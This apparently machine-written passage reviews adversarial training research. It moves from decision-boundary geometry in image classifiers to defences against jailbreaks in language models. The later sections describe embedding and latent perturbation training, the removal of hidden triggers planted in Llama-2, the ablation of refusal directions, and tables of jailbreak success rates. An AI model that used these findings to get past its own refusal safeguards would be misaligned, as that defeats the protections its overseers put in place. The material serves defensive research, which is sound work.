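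Because the robustness term doesn't contain the label, it pushes the boundary away from each image whether or not the prediction there is correct. Only the other term penalizes wrong predictions. The method of Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, trains the network to predict the correct label for every perturbed image.

Zhang and colleagues report a robust accuracy of about 57% in the setting where earlier defences reached at most about 47%. With more than two classes, TRADES compares the class probabilities at the clean and perturbed images using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. *THAT* (2021) criticises this choice for data with many classes, because classes with near-zero probability account for most of the penalty.

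Zhang and colleagues also constructed a case where lowering one error raises the other. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%.

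In this example, clean accuracy and robustness must conflict because a permitted perturbation can change the true label. An invisible change to a photograph doesn't change its true label, so the example proves that a trade-off can exist but does little to explain why clean accuracy falls on CIFAR-10.

### Margins wider than the budget requires

One possible explanation for the lost accuracy is that the boundary moves too far. Once an image's margin exceeds $\varepsilon$, widening it further gives no extra protection against attacks within the budget. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, found that adversarial training widens margins unnecessarily along certain adversarial directions, and that this hurts accuracy. If the boundary lies 20 brightness levels from a training image when 8 would be enough, the network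 misclassifies any image of another class that lies between that image and the boundary. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary* adds that larger training budgets give more images an excessive margin.

The shape of the loss may explain part of the overshoot. With two classes, a boundary at the edge of the budget leaves a loss of 0.69 at the worst perturbation. Lowering that loss to 0.13 requires a gap of 2 between the class scores at the edge. If the gap shrinks by 0.25 per brightness level, the boundary must lie another 8 levels out, so a budget of 8 levels requires a margin of 16. If the gap shrinks more slowly, the boundary must be even further out for the same loss.

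Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli correct the over-widening by adding wrongly labelled "helper" examples during training, a method they also describe in *Helper-Based Adversarial Training*. Each example lies in the over-widened region and carries the label of the neighbouring class, which pulls the boundary back towards the image. They report a notable gain in clean accuracy with no loss of robustness. Hameed and Buesser (2022) found the same benefit in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* when they added helper examples to methods designed to prevent robust overfitting.

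If clean accuracy can rise without reducing robustness, some of the usual loss of accuracy is avoidable. This excess-margin explanation is compatible with the account in which robust networks give up useful features. A wide margin in some direction means that the network relies little on how the classes differ in that direction, as the frequency experiments showed. The helper examples also resemble the relabelled images that Ilyas and colleagues used to train a network on useful non-robust features. The remedy may work by restoring some of those features where the attacker's perturbations are too small to exploit them.

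### Complex or flat

Mądry and colleagues argued that a robust network needs a more complicated decision boundary than an ordinary one, which seems to conflict with other reports that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter. Mądry's group reasoned that a fairly simple boundary may separate the training images themselves, but a robust one must avoid the whole box of permitted perturbations around each image, and may have to wind between the boxes. In support, they found that very small networks could learn MNIST by ordinary training but failed under PGD training and gave every image the same label.

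The first claim concerns how complicated a function the network needs in order to separate all the boxes. The second concerns how sharply the boundary bends at a given point. If $u$ is a direction along the boundary with length 1, and $H_g$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score gap $g$, the curvature in that direction has the size

$$\frac{|u^\top H_g\, u|}{\|\nabla_x g\|_2}$$

The curvature of the boundary is different from the curvature of the loss, and the two can move in opposite directions because the formula for the boundary divides by the gradient. Rahmati and colleagues cite Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and Qin and colleagues for the flatter boundary, but both groups had measured the loss. If training divides the gradient of the gap by eight and its second derivatives by four, the gap becomes flatter as a function of the input, but the boundary becomes twice as curved.

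In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far the decision boundary lies from 100 CIFAR-10 test images, both for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for one trained adversarially with an L2 budget of 0.5. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50 perturbations. The table shows how many images lie within each distance of the boundary, calculated from the accuracies they report.

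| L2 distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Robust, 1st direction | Robust, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

The robust network's figures at a distance of 2 are close to the ordinary network's at 0.25, so adversarial training moved the boundary about eight times as far out in both directions.

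Paiton and colleagues then measured curvature at boundary points for 50 of the images, using versions of the networks with smooth activation functions. The robust network's boundary was flatter both near the images and between test images, but the flattening was greatest near the images. The training method affected curvature much more than the architecture did.

The same experiment also suggests that the boundary wraps around the image. A CIFAR-10 network has nine boundaries between the correct class and the others. If all nine were flat, an exact search would find at most nine mutually perpendicular directions that reach a boundary, because every remaining direction would run parallel to them all. Paiton and colleagues found 50 such directions for every image, including in the robust network. Limits on pixel values and an imperfect search could explain some of the 41 extra directions, but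 having so many suggests that even the robust boundary bends a good deal.

A boundary can be nearly flat at each point and still surround the image if it is far enough away. A sphere with eight times the radius has an eighth of the curvature but still encloses its centre. Some of the measured flattening may therefore come from the eightfold increase in distance. Multiplying each curvature by the margin would remove this effect and show whether the boundary had become simpler in shape or only larger.

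Another possible measure of a boundary's complexity is how varied the classes across it are. Adversarial training made the mix of neighbouring classes more varied for eight of the ten classes in the ResNet-50 and for six in a larger network. Paiton and colleagues infer that neighbouring classes in a robust network are less closely related in meaning. But the perturbations that reach a robust network's boundary are much longer, and longer perturbations might pass into more classes in any network.

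### What a flatter boundary gives an attacker

A flat boundary is easier than a curved one to map for an attacker who sees only the model's labels. Many decision-based attacks try small random steps around a point on the boundary and use the labels to estimate which way the boundary faces. That direction barely changes along a flat boundary, so a single estimate holds over a long distance.

Rahmati and colleagues compared such attacks on 300 ImageNet photographs. One attack, GeoDA, assumes that the boundary is nearly flat. GeoDA and another attack, HopSkipJump, found perturbations of almost the same length against the ordinary ResNet-50 for the same number of queries. GeoDA's perturbations were much shorter than HopSkipJump's against the adversarially trained network, as we would expect if that network's boundary is flatter.

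Rahmati and colleagues also calculated the robustness gain, which is the length of the perturbation needed to fool the adversarially trained network divided by the length needed to fool the ordinary one. The gain was about 17 for DeepFool, which uses the network's gradients. It was lower for the decision-based attacks, and lowest when those attacks were limited to few queries. They concluded that adversarial training helps less against realistic attackers.

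But the ratio can fall without the robust network becoming easier to attack. Suppose an attack with few queries finds perturbations of length 2 for the ordinary network, ten times the minimum, and of length 8 for the robust one, about twice the minimum. The robust network's perturbations are only 4 times as long, mainly because the attack did so badly against the ordinary network. In the actual experiments, every attack still needed longer perturbations against the robust network. A flatter boundary makes the attacker's search more efficient but doesn't cancel the protection from distance.

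### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that adversarial training leaves the decision boundary much as it was, only further from the data. In a simple picture of this account, the data manifold is a horizontal sheet in a three-dimensional room, with images of cats and dogs scattered across it.

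Shamir and colleagues argue that training first brings the boundary close to the whole sheet within a few epochs, a phase they call clinging. The boundary then slowly forms shallow dimples that pass just below the cats and just above the dogs. This is easier than forming a vertical wall between the cats and the dogs because the network can make its scores change steeply in the vertical direction, where there are no images to misclassify. An attacker needs only a tiny vertical step to cross the boundary, and the step looks like noise because it leads away from all natural images.

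Adversarial training moves the images up or down but keeps their labels, so the dimples must become deeper. Shamir and colleagues contrast this with the account based on robust and non-robust features, in which the network learns something essentially different.

Their model also gives a possible geometric explanation of the experiment in which a network learned real classes from an attack's target labels. Suppose the boundary passes a distance $d$ below each cat. The attack moves the cat down by $2d$, and the new training set labels the result "dog". The new network's boundary must pass above that point, and if it passes a distance $d$ above, it lies where the old one did. An unmodified cat is then above the boundary, so the new network classifies it as a cat.

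The model explains several other findings, including why attacks on a robust network often change the visible object. In tests on CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold and found that attacks restricted to it needed an average length of 1.87, while attacks restricted to directions off it needed 0.305. If adversarial training made the second distance eight times longer, it would be about 2.4. The shortest route across the boundary would then run along the manifold, and an attack that followed it would change the visible object.

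Those distances are weaker evidence for the model than they seem. Shamir and colleagues' estimated manifold for CIFAR-10 has 128 dimensions, while the input has 3,072. If the gradient were equally likely to point in any direction, attacks confined to 128 dimensions would need to be $\sqrt{3072/128} \approx 4.9$ times longer than unrestricted ones. The measured ratio was 6.2. On MNIST it was 3.6, where chance predicts 7.0, and on ImageNet it was 5.7, where chance predicts 6.5. Most of the effect comes from the manifold having few dimensions, and only the CIFAR-10 result suggests that the gradient points off the manifold more than chance predicts.

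The estimate of the manifold is also rough. It comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 image and its rebuilt version, about 26 times the distance to the boundary, so the experiment can't establish that the boundary closely follows the true manifold. They found that the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary fell in the first few epochs and then stopped falling, as the model predicts, but a boundary could move closer to the images without following the manifold.

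The curvature measurements are harder to reconcile with deeper dimples. Shamir and colleagues expect the boundary to turn more sharply after adversarial training, but Paiton and colleagues found it flatter. If the boundary's height varies as $D\cos(\pi s/w)$, where $D$ is the depth of a dimple, $s$ the position along the manifold, and $w$ the distance between neighbouring images of opposite classes, then the curvature at the bottom of the dimple is $D\pi^2/w^2$. Dimples eight times deeper but equally wide would therefore be eight times more curved there.

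The curvature could fall only if the dimples also became much wider, or if they had flat bottoms and steep sides. Wider dimples would extend over neighbouring images of other classes, which would reduce accuracy and mean that the network had stopped responding to some of the differences between classes. The boundary would then have changed in more than the depth of its dimples. Steep sides should appear as sharp bends between images of different classes. Paiton and colleagues found a flatter boundary there as well, although they sampled only a few points and could have missed the sharpest bends.

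## What the training does in language models

An attacker can shift every pixel of a photograph by a few brightness levels, but can't change text in such small steps. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them in OpenAI's GPT-2). An attacker can replace, remove or add tokens, but can't make one token slightly more like another. There are about $10^{94}$ ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a GPT-2 prompt, and an attacker looking for the best one can use the gradient only to choose which to try first.

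Adversarial training on real text therefore takes a lot of computation. R2D2, an early method that trains on adversarial strings added to prompts, needs 2,570 passes through the network for each example. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues reduced this to 20 in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) by attacking the vectors the model computes from the text instead of the text itself.

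### Perturbing token embeddings

A language model begins by looking up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Embeddings can change by any amount, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. Xhonneux and colleagues give every token $v_i$ of the prompt its own perturbation:

$$E(v_i) + \delta_i, \qquad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

They set the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's length. This limits how far each token's embedding can move, but all the embeddings can move at once.

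Their aim was to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it has learned to refuse. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful reply $\hat{y}$. The attack looks for the perturbation $\delta^*$ that makes the harmful reply most likely, and training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta^*) + \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid E(x)+\delta^*)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)\right]$$

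The first expectation rewards the refusal and penalizes the harmful reply. The second, over ordinary requests $x_u$ and their answers $y_u$, keeps the model from refusing everything.

The gain in robustness depends on the attacks, not just on the extra training on refusals. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma model with a related objective but without perturbations, it became no more robust.

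### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation deeper into the network. If $f$ is the part of the model up to some layer and $g$ is the rest, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, minimise

$$\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

No real attacker changes hidden activations in this way. Casper and colleagues reasoned that hidden layers represent more abstract properties than the input, so perturbing them might trigger a failure even if nobody knows which input would. They also clipped the perturbed activations to the current batch's range to keep the attack away from irrelevant regions of activation space.

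Their results on text generation were mixed. They planted hidden triggers in Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, and tried to remove them by training on text without the triggers. Latent perturbations worked better than embedding perturbations on one data set and worse on another. In some configurations, both methods strengthened the model's response to the trigger, as did training with random noise.

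Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a training attack designed to elicit a specific harmful reply. The attack perturbs four layers at once, each with its own L2 budget, and only at the positions of the prompt's tokens. On Llama-3-8B, the most successful attack they tested worked 48.8% of the time before any extra training, 13.5% after refusal training, and 6.8% when they added both embedding and latent perturbations. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Because they added the two kinds of perturbation together, the Llama-3 figures don't show how much the latent one contributed.

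### Features and circuits in GPT-2

These studies measured behaviour. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, looked at what embedding attacks change inside a model. He took GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and trained copies of it on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. One copy had ordinary training. The other six minimised

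$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on the next token after a ten-step embedding attack. He tried budgets of 5%, 7.5% and 10% of the average embedding length, with $\alpha$ set to 0.2 or 0.5.

The attack raised the ordinary model's loss by 1.642 nats, which divides the probability of the correct next token by about 5 on average. It raised the most robust model's loss by 0.362 nats, which divides the probability by about 1.4.

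To guard against gradient masking, Elimadi required the ten-step attack to raise the loss by at most 0.10 nats more than a single-step attack did. Four of the six robust models passed, and a fifth missed by 0.004. A model whose loss rises by only 0.362 nats in total can pass this check easily, so the ratio of the two attacks' effects is more informative. The single-step attack achieved 89% of the ten-step attack's effect on the most robust model, compared with 45% on the ordinary one. Adversarial training similarly made the loss more nearly linear in image classifiers. Both attacks follow gradients, though, and Elimadi reports no gradient-free attack.

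An earlier attempt at adversarial training from scratch shows that catastrophic overfitting can happen in language models too. The model trained against a one-step attack had a loss of 1.20 nats under that attack and 24.70 under the ten-step one. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's tokens would give 10.8. Xhonneux and colleagues found that one-step training made Gemma about as robust as ten-step training did, but they fine-tuned a model that was already trained.

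#### Fewer active features

Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders on the activations entering the eighth of GPT-2's twelve blocks. With the same dictionary size and average number of active entries, the reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the most robust model than for the ordinary one.

However, the autoencoder error doesn't follow robustness closely. Two of the robust models lost almost the same amount under attack (0.494 and 0.495 nats), but their errors were 1.143 and 1.124. That difference is about 70% of the difference between the ordinary model and the most robust one. The model with the higher error was trained with a smaller budget and a larger $\alpha$, so the error seems to depend on the training settings as well as on the robustness they produce.

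The number of active features tracks robustness much better. Elimadi counted the dictionary features that were active at the relevant words in a name-identification task. In a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a bag to", the model should continue with "Anna". The ordinary model used 1,612 features and the most robust one 1,196, although both chose the right name over 99% of the time. Across all seven models, the count fell steadily as robustness rose.

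This doesn't settle whether robust networks store fewer features. Both autoencoders used nearly all of their 12,288 entries somewhere in the text, so the robust model may have as many features but use fewer of them on any one task. The robust model also didn't rely on a smaller share of its active entries for the task. In the robust model, 23% of the active entries accounted for 90% of their estimated influence on the answer, compared with 21% in the ordinary model.

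#### Smaller circuits, at some thresholds

A circuit is a part of the network that can reproduce a behaviour by itself. Elimadi divided GPT-2 into 156 components joined by 32,491 connections, or edges, and ranked the edges by their estimated effect on the answer. He left the top-ranked edges unchanged and gave the rest the values they would have if the names in the sentence were swapped. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each circuit recovered.

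| Edges kept | Ordinary model | Most robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |

The ordinary model needs 512 edges to recover 70% of the behaviour, and the robust model needs 1,000. At 90%, the ordinary model needs 4,000 and the robust one still needs 1,000. At 95%, they need 16,000 and 2,000. The last tenth of the ordinary model's behaviour apparently depends on thousands of weak connections. Adversarial training of a linear classifier cuts weights that each contribute a little, and something similar may be happening here, although Elimadi didn't test this.

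The ratios make the difference look larger than it is. The fourfold gap at 90% comes from a four-point difference at 1,000 edges, and the ordinary model is only one point short of 90% at 2,000. The eightfold gap at 95% is based on the first circuit to reach 95%, but the robust model drops back to 92% at 4,000 edges. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as more edges were added, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the gap would be twofold.

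At both 90% and 95%, all six robust models needed fewer edges than the ordinary one, and a robust model trained on a different collection of web text needed fewer than its own ordinary counterpart. The size of the difference is less certain than its direction, because all six were compared with the same ordinary model and Elimadi measured each circuit only once, on 200 prompts.

A second task gives weaker support. The model has to complete a year so that it comes after an earlier one, and Elimadi scored the probability it gave to valid years minus the probability it gave to invalid ones. The robust model used fewer features (360 compared with 563) and fewer edges at 95% (2,000 compared with 8,000), but its score was also lower (0.442 compared with 0.671). It may have needed fewer features and edges because it did the task less well. The score generally fell as robustness rose, much as clean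 accuracy does in image classifiers.

This is a single study, in which one author examined features at only one layer of one small model. He presents it as a starting point for tests on other models and attacks.

### How latent training reorganises refusal

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied the activations behind refusal, a behaviour that safety training is meant to produce, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. Earlier research had found that whether a chat model refuses a request depends largely on one direction in its activation space. Abbas and colleagues expected latent perturbations to spread refusal over more directions, which would make it harder to remove.

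One study compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original and two that were trained further, one with embedding perturbations and the other with latent perturbations. For each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, the researchers took the difference between the two activation vectors. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in these differences. Finally, they removed each model's refusal direction from its activations and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused.

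| Version | First direction | Second direction | Still refused after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding perturbations | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Latent perturbations | about 54% | about 20% | 16.9% |

Latent training concentrated the difference. The refusal direction taken from the model with latent training also worked best against the other two models, which suggests that it captured refusal more precisely than their own directions did.

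Abbas and colleagues concluded that latent training makes a model more vulnerable to removal of its own refusal direction. The comparison with the original model doesn't establish this, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.7% to 20.1% for the latent version and 16.9% to 23.9% for the original). The much larger gap between the two adversarially trained versions suggests that where the perturbation enters the network affects how the network represents refusal, although the training settings also differed.

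It is unclear what the two directions represent. *HARC* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B has separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing, which diverge most in its late layers. Abbas and colleagues compared harmful and harmless instructions, which differ in topic as well as in whether the model recognises harm and whether it refuses. The larger second direction could therefore reflect a clearer separation between recognising harm and refusing, or something unrelated to refusal.

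There appears to be no published replication on a newer or larger model. Work on other kinds of safety training shows that concentration isn't inevitable. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found that, across four model families, all but one of the methods it tested left the original refusal direction working as before. The method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) produced models with several working refusal directions. In Llama-3-8B, adding any one of five directions to the activations made the model refuse more than 20% of harmless requests.

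### Does the robustness carry over to real text?

The perturbations used in training rarely correspond to any text. If two embeddings have the same length and are at right angles, they are 1.41 times that length apart, which is at least 14 times the budgets Xhonneux and colleagues used. In that case, the original prompt is the only real text within the budget, so robustness to every perturbation in the budget would guarantee nothing about other prompts.

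Some of the robustness gained from training against embedding attacks carries over to real-text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters this way, and real-text attacks succeeded much less often on average, although one attack that rewrites the request still often worked on two of the models. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a real-text attack. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of about that size gives with only four data points, all versions of Gemma.

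*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation based on a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. It proves an upper limit on the transformer's error under input attacks, and this limit falls as the embedding budget used in training grows. The intuition is that if an embedding matrix $W$ stretches vectors by at most a factor $\sigma$, an input change of length $r$ moves the embedding by at most $\sigma r$, so an embedding budget of $\varepsilon$ covers every input change of length up to $\varepsilon/\sigma$. However, the inputs in this model are continuous vectors, so the theory does not account for the discrete jumps between tokens in text.

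*MixAT* (2025) tested the limits of the transfer by running several attacks on each request and counting the request as broken if any attack succeeded. The table gives success rates against Zephyr-7B, an openly available chat model.

| Perturbations used in training | Paraphrase | Repeated rewriting by another model | Gradient-guided added text | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% |
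| Embeddings | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% |
| Hidden activations | 30.0% | 27.5% | 20.0% | 52.5% |
| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| Paraphrases with perturbed embeddings | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |

Training on embedding perturbations protects best against attacks that add text, while training on paraphrases protects best against attacks that rewrite the request. Perturbing the embeddings of paraphrases combines both protections, probably because each paraphrase gives the attack a new starting point far from the original request. The row for hidden activations makes that method look better than it is, because the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 56.2% to 22.9%. A second version of this latent training kept the score at 55.4%, but for 97.5% of requests, at least one attack succeeded.

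In the embedding-trained model, an attack that rewrites text without using gradients beats the gradient-guided attack by more than 40 points. In an image classifier, this would be a warning sign of gradient masking. Here the two attacks search different sets of texts, so the gap may exist only because training covered one set better than the other.

Work from 2026 also points to narrow training coverage as the main weakness. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report that adversarially trained models still fail when someone translates a request or makes a simple grammatical change to it. They attribute this to training sets that include too little of the variety in real prompts, and report much better robustness when another model generates more varied prompts for the embedding attacks to perturb. *Target-free Latent Safety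 Alignment* (2026) finds that coverage of replies is similarly narrow, because latent attacks aim for only a few of the forms a harmful answer can take.

Failures on translated requests suggest that training on perturbed vectors often makes a model resistant to attacks close to the prompts it has seen, without giving it a feature that detects harm however a request is worded. A model that had learned to respond to the harm itself should not fail when the request is translated.
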